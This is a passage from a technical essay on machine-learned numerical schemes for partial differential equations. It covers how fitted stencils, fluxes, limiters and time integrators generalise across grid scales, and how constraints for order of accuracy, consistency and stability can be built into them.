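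The distinction between correction and emulation has also become less clear. *EddyFormer* (2025) describes a network for three-dimensional turbulence that can do either. As an emulator, it predicts the next velocity field from the current one. As a correction, it also receives the output of a coarse simulation and predicts only the correction to it, scaled by a factor of 0.00001, the estimated size of the coarse solver's error.

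## Why can a stencil fitted at one scale fail at another?

Stencil coefficients derived by Taylor expansion make the error vanish as waves become long compared with the grid spacing. Fitted coefficients are chosen to make the error small for the waves in the training solutions, so they generally differ from the Taylor coefficients. A stencil with one adjustable number is enough to show the consequences.

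### One coefficient and one wave

The calculation here is an illustration, not a published experiment. Put a free multiplier a (no longer the speed of the water) in front of the central difference:

uₓ ≈ a [u(x + h) − u(x − h)] / 2h.

Taylor expansion gives a = 1. Suppose we instead fit a to waves with θ = kh = 1, which have about six grid points per wavelength. The plain central difference gives sin 1 = 0.841 times the true slope of these waves, so the fit gives a = 1/0.841 = 1.188 and zero training error. The table shows the relative error in the slope of other waves.

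| θ = kh | Grid points per wavelength | Taylor coefficient, a = 1 | Fitted coefficient, a = 1.188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | −54.5% | −46.0% |
| 1 | 6.3 | −15.9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | −4.1% | +13.9% |
| 0.25 | 25.1 | −1.0% | +17.6% |
| 0.125 | 50.3 | −0.3% | +18.5% |

The fitted stencil is the more accurate of the two for waves with fewer than about 8.6 points per wavelength, but it is less accurate for longer waves. Refining the grid therefore makes its answer worse, and its error tends to 18.8% as the grid spacing h goes to zero.

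Each row with θ < 1 can describe two situations. The last row could be the training wave on a grid eight times finer, or a wave eight times longer on the original grid. The error depends only on θ, so the stencil is wrong by 18.5% either way. Smoother data and a finer grid are therefore the same shift away from the training data, though a user might expect either one to reduce the error.

If we use this stencil to move dye along a channel at speed 1, with a suitable time integrator and short enough steps, the computation is stable and converges as we refine the grid, but to a solution in which the dye moves at speed 1.188. Lax and Richtmyer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires consistency as well as stability.

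The usual check by successive refinement doesn't catch this failure. For the slope of sin x at x = 0, which is exactly 1, the fitted stencil gives 1.000 with h = 1, 1.139 with h = 0.5 and 1.176 with h = 0.25. The ratio of successive differences is 3.8, the same as for the plain central difference, so the formula appears to be second-order accurate. The usual estimate of the remaining error, a third of the last difference, is 0.012, but the true error is 0.176. Only a comparison with a known solution or a different scheme would show the problem.

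### The data decide which scales are served

Real training sets contain many waves at once. Let S(k) be the average squared amplitude of the wave with wavenumber k in the training data, and let g = sin θ/θ be the factor by which the central difference changes its slope. The fit then minimises

∫ S k² (a g − 1)² dk,

and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = ∫ S k² g dk / ∫ S k² g² dk.

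Since k g = sin θ/h, this is an average of each wave's ideal multiplier 1/g, weighted by S sin²θ. Long waves have small weights because their slopes are small, so a given relative error in them adds little to the loss.

For two waves of equal amplitude, one with θ = 1 and one with θ = 0.25, the formula gives a = 1.174. This reduces the relative root-mean-square error in the combined slope from 15.4% with the Taylor stencil to 4.1%, but raises the error in the longer wave from 1.0% to 16.2%. If the longer wave has four times the amplitude, so that both waves are equally steep, the formula gives a = 1.085, and the errors are +7.4% in the longer wave and −8.7% in the shorter one.

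Solutions with shocks raise the coefficient further. The squared amplitudes of a jump fall off like 1/k², which offsets the factor k² in the formula, so every wavenumber up to the grid's limit has equal weight. The formula then gives a = 1.306 over the range from θ = 0 to π. A coefficient fitted to shocks would overestimate gentle slopes by 31%.

The same bias arises when estimating a physical constant with a stencil. In *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2025) fitted the conductivity k (not a wavenumber here) in the equation −k uₓₓ = f. They replaced uₓₓ with a standard finite-difference stencil of order q and drew f from polynomials of degree p. If p is less than q, the stencil is exact and the fit recovers k. Otherwise, truncation error biases the estimate by an amount proportional to hᵠ. For quadratic f and the three-point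 stencil, the estimate is 0.47% too low at h = 0.1 and 0.12% too low at h = 0.05, according to their closed formula.

Even infinitely many noise-free samples would not reduce this error. More varied data make it larger, because each higher power of x adds another truncation error and the model has only one parameter to compensate for them all.

More coefficients make the conflict less severe. A five-point stencil, for example, can be exact at θ = 1 and still have the right limit as θ goes to zero. But every fixed stencil has a limited number of coefficients, and minimizing the loss uses any remaining freedom to fit the scales that dominate the data.

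### What a network adds

A network can choose the coefficients afresh at each grid point, which gets round the compromise if the nearby values show what scale of wave is present. For a single wave they do:

[u(x + h) + u(x − h)] / 2u(x) = cos θ,

wherever u(x) is not zero. From three neighbouring values, then, a network can work out θ and apply the ideal multiplier a(θ) = θ/sin θ. If the training set covers every θ from 0.8 to 1.2, a good fit is accurate throughout that range. Nothing in the data fixes the multiplier outside it.

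Two networks with practically the same training and validation error could extrapolate differently. One might follow the straight line in cos θ that matches the ideal multiplier at both ends of the training range and stays within 0.7% of it in between. For very long waves, this line gives 0.959, an error of −4.1%. Another might level off below θ = 0.8, at the last value it was trained on, which gives an error of +11.5% for the same waves. Which of the two training produces would depend on the network's design and starting weights.

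Queiruga and colleagues also trained a matrix to map f directly to the solution u. They proved that, for linear models like this one, gradient descent recovers the true operator on the span of the training data. For any component of f outside that span, the matrix keeps the response its starting weights gave it, even if more samples of the same kind are added.

To check this, they trained on each of 25 data sets, made of sines, cosines, polynomials and piecewise linear functions, and tested on all the others. The test error jumped, in some cases by a factor of about ten billion, when a test function lay outside the span of the training data. Training on piecewise linear functions, which can represent any set of grid values, avoided this problem and recovered the operator. More complex polynomials also improved the fitted matrix, although they had worsened the one-parameter fit. The right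 choice of training data therefore depends on what is being fitted.

A mixture of waves is ambiguous because three grid values whose ratio lies between −1 and 1 always fit some single wave, so the network assigns one θ to a mixture that has several. Telling two waves apart generally takes six neighbouring values, and real solutions contain far more than two waves, so the network has to rely on which mixtures are common in its training data.

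Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning high-accuracy numerical schemes for hyperbolic equations on coarse meshes*, measured how such a network performs on waves of different scales. Their network computes six stencil weights from six neighbouring values. A fixed final layer makes the weights at least second-order accurate whatever the network outputs, which rules out an error like the 18.8% above. They trained the network on smooth moving bumps and compared it with a sixth-order central scheme and a fifth-order upwind scheme. All three behaved similarly for small θ. For θ between about 1.3 and 2.0, the fitted scheme moved waves at slightly more accurate speeds than the other two.

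In three-dimensional tests, the fitted scheme's advantage also shrank away from the training data. The training bumps had widths of 0.2 to 0.3 on a grid with spacing 0.1. On a test bump of width 0.25, the fitted scheme's mean error was 0.000048, about a twelfth of the better classical scheme's. On a bump of width 0.32, the classical errors fell, as expected for a smoother solution, but the fitted scheme's error more than tripled. It was still more accurate, but only by a factor of 1.7. The second bump was also taller and faster than any in training, so its width may not be the only cause.

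### Worst case and average

A classical error bound, such as h²M/6 for the central difference, holds for every function in a class and every h, so someone who has never seen the function can still use it.

The result of a fit describes the mean error over a population of solutions, on the grids used for training. An average squared error of 0.01 could come from ninety-nine perfect runs and one with a squared error of 1. A low average error on one population also implies little about the error on another. If no kind of case is more than R times as common in the new population as in the training population, the average error can rise at most R-fold. If the new population includes cases that the old one lacked, there is no such limit. In the two-wave example, a user who applies the stencil only to the longer wave gets an error of 16.2%, not the 4.1% average.

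In *Operator Learning*, Subedi and Tewari (2025) formally define average error for networks that map one function to another. They take the expected error over a population, then the worst case over a family of such populations. This is much weaker than a classical bound because the training and test functions in each population come from the same distribution. According to Subedi and Tewari, researchers often draw input functions from a Gaussian random process with a parameter that sets how smooth they are. One way to test a network outside its training population is to use a different value of that parameter for the test set.

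A method tuned for low average error on the solutions that actually occur can still do well on those solutions when the grid is too coarse for the classical bound to be useful, as the fitted Burgers stencils did.

We can split the error that a user sees into four parts. Let E(f) be the average error of a solver f over the training population and E′(f) its average error over the cases met in use. Let b be the best solver of the chosen form for the training population, s the one that does best on the finite training sample, and o the one that the optimiser actually delivers. Then

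E′(o) = E(b) + [E(s) − E(b)] + [E(o) − E(s)] + [E′(o) − E(o)].

- **Discretisation error**, E(b), remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because the grid values lack information or the stencil is too simple to use it.
- **Sampling error**, E(s) − E(b), comes from having a limited number of training solutions.
- **Fitting error**, E(o) − E(s), comes from an optimiser that stops short of the best fit.
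- **Shift error**, E′(o) − E(o), comes from a difference between the training population and the cases in use. It can be negative if those cases happen to be easier.

For the stencil fitted at θ = 1, the first three parts are zero, so the whole 18.5% error at θ = 0.125 is shift. More samples, a larger network or longer training can reduce the first three parts, and the error on held-out solutions from the training population measures their sum but not the shift. A Taylor stencil involves no sampling or fitting, and the bound applies directly to the cases in use. Subedi and Tewari divide the error differently, into approximation, truncation, discretisation and statistical errors, all defined for a single population. They treat a change of smoothness at test time separately.

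### Errors that cancel at one time step

The same thing happens in time. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, studied networks that learn the rate of change of a system by running an ordinary time integrator over it during training. Their simplest case is dx/dt = λx, with one learned number w standing in for λ. If the integrator is forward Euler, which multiplies the current rate by the time step Δt, a perfect fit satisfies

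1 + wΔt = exp(λΔt).

With λ = −1 and Δt = 0.1, this gives w = −0.952, which is 4.8% off. At the training time step, this error exactly cancels the error of the Euler method. With a smaller step, the Euler error shrinks but the error in w remains, so the computed solution converges to one that decays too slowly. If w is instead fitted through the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the rate four times per step, its error is only about one part in a million.

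Krishnapriyan and colleagues found the pattern in real training runs on an oscillator, two pendulum models, a predator–prey system and a swirling flow. The error of a model trained with Euler dipped sharply at the training time step and was higher at smaller and larger steps. The error of a model trained with Runge–Kutta fell as the step shrank and then levelled off at a small value. A more accurate integrator during training thus leaves less numerical error for the network to compensate for, at least in the smooth, non-chaotic systems they considered.

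In these examples the fit hides an error made by the time integrator. In *Time integration schemes based on neural networks for solving partial differential equations*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that a learned time integrator could also hide an error made by the spatial stencil. They trained a network to supply the six coefficients of a three-step method, which computes the next state from the last three states and their rates of change. One version had no constraints. A semi-constrained version had to satisfy the root condition, which keeps errors bounded as the time step goes to zero. A fully constrained version also had to be consistent.

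The advection test used a wave with two periods on 16 cells, so θ was 0.785. At this θ, the central difference returns 90% of the true slope, so a conventional method moves the wave about 10% too slowly, however accurately it steps through time. The unconstrained network learned to advance the wave by almost the right distance. A three-step method can do this if its weights for the rates of change add up to 1.11 instead of 1, which is equivalent to using the multiplier a. At the highest wave speed, the unconstrained network's mean squared error was 0.00006, against 0.230 for Runge–Kutta. The semi-constrained version reached 0.015, and the fully constrained one was no better than Runge–Kutta.

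The network was trained at one wave speed, and the improvement held at nine others between 0.1 and 1. All of these tests used the same profile on the same grid, so θ never changed. If the correction is in effect a multiplier of 1.11, then on a grid twice as fine the wave would run about 8% too fast, while the ordinary scheme's wave would run only 2.6% too slow.

In Yan and colleagues' heat equation tests, a correction learned at a diffusivity of 0.5 failed at lower diffusivities. The unconstrained scheme's mean squared error was about an eighteenth of Runge–Kutta's at 0.6, but four times Runge–Kutta's at 0.2 and 27 times at 0.1. A simple calculation suggests that the scheme learned a roughly constant correction, although the correction needed is proportional to the diffusivity. On their grid, the spatial scheme makes a wave decay 1.3% too slowly, so the missing damping is 0.25 per unit time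 at the training diffusivity and only 0.05 at 0.1. A time integrator that always added a damping of 0.3 would have a squared error about 24 times Runge–Kutta's at 0.1 and four times at 0.2, close to the measured ratios. The match is poorer at high diffusivities, so the correction was not exactly constant. The semi-constrained scheme did better, with an error about twice Runge–Kutta's at 0.1 and lower than Runge–Kutta's at the other diffusivities tested.

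In their last test, Yan and colleagues combined the learned time integrators with Bar-Sinai and colleagues' fitted stencils for Burgers' equation, on a grid 32 times coarser than the reference. Over 20 random forces, the unconstrained scheme reduced the mean squared error by 18% on average, though it was worse than Runge–Kutta in three cases. To check whether this scheme had found a more accurate way to step through time, they tried conventional three-, four- and five-step methods of increasing order. None reduced the error, since nearly all of it came from the coarse grid. They concluded that the learned scheme was cancelling spatial error and would probably have to be retrained for each grid, equation and spatial scheme. A single fixed set of coefficients, close to the network's average output, worked almost as well as the network.

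Later work fits this conclusion. In *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, corrections trained with one time integrator stayed stable and accurate with others, but they depended strongly on the spatial scheme. This would be expected if the network had learned mostly to offset the spatial scheme's errors. *Neural Network-Assisted Refinement of Traditional Schemes for One-Dimensional Scalar Conservation Laws* (2026) reports learned slope limiters that beat classical ones across a range of time steps, but the limiters were trained separately for each configuration, so the results do not show how a single limiter performs when the grid changes.

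Another approach is to include the step size in the fit. *Neural network-enhanced integrators for simulating ordinary differential equations* (2025) does this by training a network on the leading term of the integrator's error, which scales with a known power of the step size. The correction can then shrink with the step size, though this argument applies only to states in the region covered by the training data.

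A network can also work with different step sizes if it learns the rate of change and leaves the time-stepping to a conventional method, but this doesn't restore classical convergence. In *Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet* (2025), a network supplies the time derivative and an Euler method advances the solution. Shorter steps reduced the error only until the network's own error dominated. For the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of two materials separating, the error was almost the same at every step size tested. Very short steps can even increase the error, because the solver applies the slightly wrong network many more times.

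## Can an order of accuracy be built into a learned scheme?

The three-point stencil that we fitted at a single scale moved long waves 18.8% too fast on every grid, because nothing in the fit required it to get the slope of a long wave right. A designer can add that requirement as a few linear equations for the coefficients, and a fixed final layer can make any network satisfy them. This guarantees the scheme an order of accuracy for smooth solutions, as long as the coefficients stay bounded. Convergence also needs stability, which these equations do not provide.

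### Exactness on polynomials

Consider a stencil that estimates the slope of u at x from neighbouring values, with coefficient cⱼ on the point j cells away:

u′(x) ≈ (1/h) Σ cⱼ u(x + jh).

A Taylor expansion of each value about x turns the right-hand side into

(u/h) Σ cⱼ + u′ Σ j cⱼ + (h u″/2) Σ j² cⱼ + …

The formula is therefore consistent if Σ cⱼ = 0 and Σ j cⱼ = 1, which makes it exact for constants and straight lines. If Σ j² cⱼ = 0 as well, it is exact for parabolas and has order 2. Each further power of j adds one equation and raises the order by one, so order m requires m + 1 equations and leaves N − m − 1 free coefficients on a stencil of N points. A finite-volume scheme uses each polynomial's cell averages instead of its point values.

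We can write these conditions as a matrix equation Ac = b. Every solution is then one particular solution c*, such as a classical formula, plus multiples of the vectors v for which Av = 0. On three points with order 1, c* can be the central difference (−½, 0, ½), and the only v, up to scaling, is (1, −2, 1). Adding −½ times v gives the upwind difference for flow to the right, and adding +½ times v gives the downwind one.

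Bar-Sinai and colleagues let the network output only the numbers that the accuracy equations leave free, so every possible output gives coefficients that satisfy those equations exactly. For a slope computed from six points with order 1, there are four such numbers. They got their best results with order 1, the weakest requirement that still ensures consistency. Zhou and colleagues use the same construction for their six flux weights, with two equations and four network outputs.

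Stevens and Colonius (2020), in *FiniteNet*, reach the same end by a different route. Their network proposes a complete set of coefficients ĉ, and a last step replaces it with the nearest set that satisfies the equations:

c = ĉ + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(b − Aĉ).

A and b are known constants, so this step is a fixed layer with no weights to train. Stevens and Colonius also start from the coefficients that give the highest possible order, have the network output a change to them, and add a loss term that penalises large changes. The scheme therefore stays close to the classical formula where the network has learned nothing useful.

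The layer has to be in place during training. Suppose we treat the fitted three-point stencil as a five-point stencil with zeros at the ends and apply the formula only after training. The coefficients one cell away shrink from ±0.594 to ±0.575, and those two cells away become ∓0.038. The stencil is now consistent, but it underestimates the slope of the training wave by 10%, which the original stencil gave exactly. An optimiser that trains through the layer can find coefficients that are consistent and also give the correct slope for the training wave.

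### The price on fine grids

The five-point stencil

uₓ ≈ [b₁(u(x + h) − u(x − h)) + b₂(u(x + 2h) − u(x − 2h))] / 2h

is symmetric, so it is automatically exact for constants and parabolas. Consistency adds the condition b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, which leaves one free number. If we use it to fit waves with θ = kh = 1 exactly, the second condition is b₁ sin 1 + b₂ sin 2 = 1, and the solution is b₁ = 1.410 and b₂ = −0.205. The table shows the relative error in the slope, next to the unconstrained three-point fit and the classical fourth-order formula, which has b₁ = 4/3 and b₂ = −1/6.

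| θ = kh | Grid points per wavelength | Three-point fit, no constraint | Five-point fit, b₁ + 2b₂ = 1 | Classical order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | −46.0% | −28.1% | −33.1% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | −3.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | +13.9% | +0.70% | −0.20% |
| 0.25 | 25.1 | +17.6% | +0.22% | −0.01% |
| 0.125 | 50.3 | +18.5% | +0.06% | −0.001% |

The error of the constrained scheme goes to zero as the grid is refined. For small θ it is about 0.038θ², compared with 0.167θ² for the plain central difference, so the scheme has order 2. It is more accurate than the fourth-order formula for waves with fewer than about 8.6 grid points per wavelength. For longer waves it is less accurate, and the ratio of its error to that of the fourth-order formula grows without limit as the wavelength increases.

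The guaranteed order applies only as h becomes small. When we halve h repeatedly, starting from θ = 1, the error first rises from zero to 0.70%, then falls by a factor of 3.1 and then by 3.8, close to the factor of 4 expected for order 2. Someone who stopped after the first halving would conclude that the scheme does not converge.

We could instead require order 4, which adds the condition b₁ + 8b₂ = 0. The only solution is then the classical formula, which leaves nothing to fit. Each order built into a stencil of fixed width reduces the number of free parameters by one.

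Numerical analysts were trading order of accuracy for smaller errors on short waves long before anyone fitted stencils to simulations. In *Dispersion-Relation-Preserving Finite Difference Schemes for Computational Acoustics*, Tam and Webb (1993) settled for order 4 on a seven-point stencil that could have had order 6, and chose the remaining free coefficient to minimise the total error in the wavenumber for all θ up to π/2. From their coefficients we can calculate that the error in the slope of a wave with four points per wavelength (θ = π/2) is 1.6%, compared with 6.6% for the sixth-order formula. At θ = 0.5 the sixth-order formula is more accurate, with an error of 0.01% compared with 0.10%. In effect, their training distribution weighted θ evenly over a stated range, so a user can tell from the design which waves the scheme suits.

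Similarly, the fixed coefficients that Bar-Sinai and colleagues fitted to whole solutions outperformed standard ones on coarse grids but not always on fine ones. For the KdV equation at resample factors of 2 and 4, they had a lower error than the standard scheme at early times but then became less stable.

### What the equations leave open

The linear equations do not limit the size of the coefficients. On three points, adding s times (1, −2, 1) to the central difference leaves an error of about s h u″. The upwind difference has s = −½, so a network that outputs s = 50 produces an error a hundred times larger, although its formula still has order 1. If s grew in proportion to 1/h as the grid was refined, the error would not shrink.

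Numerical analysts who work with scattered points instead of grids state the missing condition explicitly. *A meshfree exterior calculus for generalizable and data-efficient learning of physics* (Shaffer, Kinch and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem of Mirzaei's with three hypotheses. The stencil must be exact for polynomials up to some degree, the absolute values of its coefficients must sum to less than a constant times 1/h (for a first derivative), and it must use only points within a fixed multiple of h. A constraint layer on a narrow stencil satisfies the first and third hypotheses, but the bound on the coefficients has to come from the design of the network.

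Zhou and colleagues' network has such a bound, although they introduced its ingredients for other reasons. They rescale the six inputs to run from 0 to 1, and their hidden layers end in a tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, so the four outputs cannot exceed a limit set by the last layer's weights. On fine grids, six neighbouring values of a smooth solution lie almost on a straight line. Away from peaks and troughs, the rescaled inputs therefore form nearly the same rising or falling sequence every time, and the network returns nearly the same coefficients. The scheme should then behave like a fixed stencil with the built-in order of 2, and classical schemes of order 5 and 6 should eventually become more accurate as the grid is refined. Its advantage in their tests was on coarse grids.

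The consistency equations also don't guarantee stability. For the advection equation with speed 1, the central difference plus s times (1, −2, 1) satisfies both equations for any s, so the network is free to choose s = 0.05. The error of that stencil shrinks in proportion to h, but the added term acts as diffusion in reverse, and a sawtooth with θ = π grows at a rate of 4s/h. For h = 0.01, it grows by a factor of nearly 500 million in one unit of time, and a finer grid makes the growth faster.

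A higher order does not guarantee a better scheme either. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, a three-dimensional vortex breaks down into turbulence. On a grid of 32 points in each direction, the classical sixth-order central scheme became unstable after time 4.2, while the fifth-order upwind scheme and the learned scheme, which has a guaranteed order of only 2, kept running. The learned scheme took 1,057 seconds and the upwind scheme took 528, but the upwind scheme needed 43 points in each direction and 2,015 seconds to match the learned scheme's accuracy.

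Stevens and Colonius write that the order constraint lets them prove convergence at a known rate, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof of stability. By Lax and Richtmyer's theorem, a proof of convergence would need both consistency and stability, so they have established only consistency. They rely on training for stability. They run the solver for 100 steps from random starting data, or 200 for the KS equation, and minimise the error over the whole run. When the random starting weights gave an unstable scheme, this training soon made it stable. That is useful evidence of stability for data like the training data. Flux form, which keeps the total of u constant, also tends to help in practice.

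Taylor's theorem requires a smooth solution, so the constraint does not guarantee any order of accuracy at a jump. The gains there come entirely from the fit to the training data. Stevens and Colonius tested advection of random profiles with jumps, and their scheme had a lower error than fifth-order WENO in 999 of 1,000 runs. Its mean squared error was typically about 54% of WENO's for advection, 30% for Burgers' equation without viscosity and 24% for the KS equation, where individual runs varied widely. On the advection problem, the learned scheme kept jumps sharper but added small oscillations, which increase the squared error less than smearing does. The gain was greatest for the largest jumps.

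### Fluxes, limiters and WENO weights

In many learned schemes for conservation laws, the network outputs the flux between two cells directly instead of stencil coefficients. Consistency then requires the numerical flux F to equal the true flux f(u) whenever every input equals u.

Suppose a network misses this by a small amount e(u). On a fine grid, neighbouring cells hold almost equal values, so the scheme approximates

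uₜ + [f(u) + e(u)]ₓ = 0

instead of the original equation. Waves then travel at speed f′ + e′. If e′ is 0.01 where f′ is 1, they run 1% too fast on every grid, as with the inconsistent stencil. A constant e does no harm, since only differences between fluxes enter the scheme.

A designer can rule out the mismatch in several ways. One is to let the network estimate only the value of u at the cell edge, with weights that add up to 1, and to put that value into the known formula for f, as Bar-Sinai and colleagues do. If the network must output the flux itself, we can write

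F = f((u_L + u_R)/2) − (u_R − u_L) N(u_L, u_R),

where u_L and u_R are the two cell averages and N is the network. When the averages are equal, the second term vanishes whatever N is.

A learned scheme can also blend two classical fluxes. In *Comparison to control oscillations in high-order Finite Volume schemes*, Hillebrand, Klein and Öffner (2022) combine a robust low-order flux g with an accurate high-order flux H as αg + (1 − α)H. They compare three methods for choosing α between 0 and 1, one of which is a neural network. Every blend is consistent because both fluxes are, and the scheme is locally conservative, so the Lax–Wendroff theorem applies. But the order of accuracy depends on α. The low-order flux contributes an error of about α times h, so to keep order p the network has to make α shrink at least as fast as hᵖ⁻¹ in smooth regions. If α levels off at 0.01, the scheme is first-order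 with about a hundredth of the low-order flux's error, and it can appear high-order until the grid is fine enough for that error to dominate.

The fifth-order WENO scheme takes a weighted average of three estimates, each of order 3, whose leading errors are −1/4, +1/12 and −1/12 of h³u‴. If a network chooses the weights, the scheme keeps at least order 3 as long as they add up to 1. Order 5 requires the errors to cancel, which happens for the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the network returns 0.12, 0.58 and 0.30 on smooth data, the size of the error is about 0.0067h³u‴. This is about a twelfth of the error of the better single estimates, but it still shrinks only in proportion to h³. Bezgin, Schmidt and Adams (2022) trained a network to compute the weights of a three-point WENO scheme, and Xue and colleagues (2022) trained one to detect which data are smooth.

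The slope limiters in *Neural Network-Assisted Refinement of Traditional Schemes for One-Dimensional Scalar Conservation Laws* have only five trainable numbers, one of which determines whether the scheme is second-order. If a and b are the differences between a cell's average and those of its left and right neighbours, the limiter sets the change across the cell to (a + b)Φ(r), where r = a/(a + b). In smooth flow a and b are nearly equal, so r is about ½, and the change is correct only if Φ(½) = ½. The usual classical limiters all satisfy this condition. In the learned limiters Φ(½) is trainable, so training may or may not preserve second-order accuracy, but fixing Φ(½) at ½ would guarantee it.

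### Errors measured under refinement

Baba, Bayen and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Network Solver for First Order Hyperbolic Nonlinear PDEs*, tested how the error of a learned flux changes as the grid is refined. Their smaller network has about 1,200 weights and computes the flux from the averages of two neighbouring cells. They trained it on about 2,000 problems that each start from a single jump, then tested it on starting profiles with ten flat pieces, using cells five times wider than in training. On a traffic-flow equation, with Δt/h held at 0.1, its error fell at about the same rate as that of Godunov's scheme and was lower on every grid.

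The equation makes this kind of transfer easier. It has no viscosity and therefore no length scale, and the solution around a single jump depends only on x/t. At a fixed ratio Δt/h, a two-cell flux therefore has to solve the same problem at a jump on every grid. A viscous shock has a fixed thickness, so the network's inputs across it would change with the grid.

Baba and colleagues report that their trained fluxes satisfy the consistency condition. The network has no constraint layer, so it learns this property in training and satisfies it only as accurately as it fits the data. The fluxes are not monotone, meaning that they sometimes decrease when the left value increases or increase when the right value increases. Standard convergence proofs for Godunov's scheme and its relatives depend on monotonicity. Baba and colleagues think that giving it up helps explain the better accuracy, which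 is plausible because monotone schemes are at most first-order accurate.

They prove that for any error tolerance there is a grid and a network size for which the best network reaches that tolerance. The proof compares the best network with one that imitates the Lax–Friedrichs flux, a classical flux known to converge. Small differences between the two fluxes can grow by a factor of up to 1 + 2MΔt/h per step, where M limits how quickly the flux responds to its inputs. With M = 1 and Δt/h = 0.1, that is 1.2 per step, or about 80 million over a hundred steps, so the network size required by the proof grows with the number of steps. To stay within the theorem, a user who refines the grid would have to train a new and larger network each time. The experiment is better evidence about practical use because it runs one trained network on several grids, as users do.

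On Burgers' equation, the two-cell network had a mean squared error of 0.00083, against 0.0018 for Godunov's scheme and 0.0026 for WENO. WENO's larger error is not very surprising, because the test profiles consist entirely of jumps and flat stretches. A larger network that uses four cells at five successive times reached 0.00022. A discontinuous Galerkin scheme, which stores a polynomial in each cell, reached 0.00010 but ran far more slowly in the implementation tested.

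*Neural Network-Assisted Refinement* compares its learned limiters with a network by Morand and colleagues (2024) that outputs the entire flux, again on a traffic-flow equation. The table shows the paper's root-mean-square-type errors, multiplied by 1,000, and the observed order we calculated from them for each halving of h.

| Scheme | Δt/h | 101 points | 201 points | 401 points | Order, first halving | Order, second halving |
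|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole flux learned | 0.5 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Limiter learned | 0.5 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Whole flux learned | 0.25 | 20.1 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Limiter learned | 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Low orders are normal here because jumps limit the order to one half. The learned limiter was more accurate throughout, but its order fell with each refinement and dropped to 0.37 at the larger time step. Learning is probably not the only cause, since the classical MC limiter also converged slowly on Burgers' equation at the same ratio Δt/h = 0.5, with an order that fell from 0.35 to 0.29 over four grids. All these schemes use a first-order time step, which may account for much of the slow convergence.

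The study fitted the limiters separately on each grid, and those fitted on finer grids were less aggressive, meaning they did not allow slopes as steep. On a coarse grid, the optimiser uses steep slopes to offset numerical diffusion, and a finer grid has less diffusion to offset. A limiter trained at one spacing would therefore overcorrect at a finer one. The best limiter also depended on the type of starting data and the length of the run, and the study concludes that the optimal choice "is not universal".

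### Learning the iteration instead of the formula

A network can also be combined with classical accuracy without changing the discretisation. Many schemes have to solve a large system of equations Au = f, for example to find the pressure in an incompressible flow at each time step. Programs usually do this by iteration, and a network can make the iteration faster.

For any trial solution u of the discrete equations Au = f, the program can compute the residual r = f − Au. A learned preconditioner is a network N that estimates the correction to u from the residual. The program updates u to u + N(r) and repeats this until the residual is as small as the user wants. The relative error is at most the relative residual times the condition number of A, which measures how much A can magnify errors. For −uₓₓ = f on 100 cells, the condition number is about 4,000, so a relative residual of 10⁻⁸ guarantees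 an error of at most about 0.004% relative to the exact solution of the discrete equations. Checking this requires no information about the network's training data.

A bad network slows the solver but does not make the final answer less accurate. Reducing the error by a factor of 10⁸ takes 27 updates if each one halves the error, and about 1,800 if each reduces it by only 1%. The network must return zero for a zero residual, or the iteration will never settle. The program also needs a safeguard against updates that increase the error, such as taking a classical step whenever the network's update fails to reduce the residual. The theory of the widely used conjugate gradient method also requires a preconditioner that is linear, symmetric, positive definite and unchanged throughout the solve. An ordinary nonlinear network does not meet these conditions, so developers have to restrict its form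 or use an iteration that tolerates a changing preconditioner.

Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees*, designed a solver that leaves the exact discrete solution unchanged, whatever the network's weights. Each iteration takes a step of a classical method, applies a linear network to the change that step made, and adds the result. At the exact discrete solution the classical step changes nothing, so the network adds nothing. They trained the solver on a single geometry, and it worked on other shapes and boundary conditions, two to three times faster than established solvers.

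A network can also be used only to supply the starting guess. If the error must fall by a factor of 10⁸, a guess with an error of 1% already provides a factor of 100, which saves a quarter of the work for an iteration that converges at a steady rate. The saving is larger if the network removes the part of the error that the iteration reduces slowly. Simple relaxation methods such as Jacobi's, which update each point from its neighbours, damp short waves quickly and long ones hardly at all. On 100 cells with a standard weighting, one sweep shrinks every wave shorter than four cells by at least a factor of three, but reduces the longest wave by only 0.03%. *Blending neural operators and relaxation methods in PDE numerical solvers* (Zhang, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) therefore alternates relaxation sweeps with a trained network, which reduces the long waves more effectively.

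This route reduces the computation needed to solve the discrete equations, and the final answer has the same truncation error as the classical scheme on that grid. It cannot make a coarse grid as accurate as a fine one, though a fitted stencil sometimes can. It also doesn't help explicit schemes that have no system to solve.

### A bound with a term that refinement does not remove

A small residual shows that the program has solved the equations it was given, but those equations may be wrong if they contain a learned physical law. Shaffer and colleagues' method learns such a law for steady problems in which something is conserved, such as heat, but the relation between the flux and the state is unknown. A network learns to compute the flux between two neighbouring points from the average of u at those points and the rate of change of u between them. The program then assembles these fluxes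 into a conservation law on any cloud of points and solves it by Newton's method.

To turn the fluxes into a balance at each point, the method assigns an artificial area to every connection between points. It chooses the smallest areas, in a weighted sense, that make the divergence exact for all linear vector fields. This is the same kind of problem as the smallest-change step in *FiniteNet*, but here one sparse linear system covers the whole cloud. The system has five equations per interior point in two dimensions and nine in three. A system that treated each point separately could be exact for polynomials or conserve exactly, but not both.

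Shaffer and colleagues prove that the error of the computed solution is at most

C_stab (C_disc h + C_flux γ),

where h measures the spacing of the points and γ is the largest error of the learned law over the range of inputs it meets. C_disc and C_flux are constants that don't depend on the particular geometry, within a class of reasonably uniform point clouds. C_stab measures how strongly the equation amplifies errors, and it may vary with h. The proof requires the learned flux to respond weakly to changes in u, compared with a fixed amount of diffusion that the method adds for stability.

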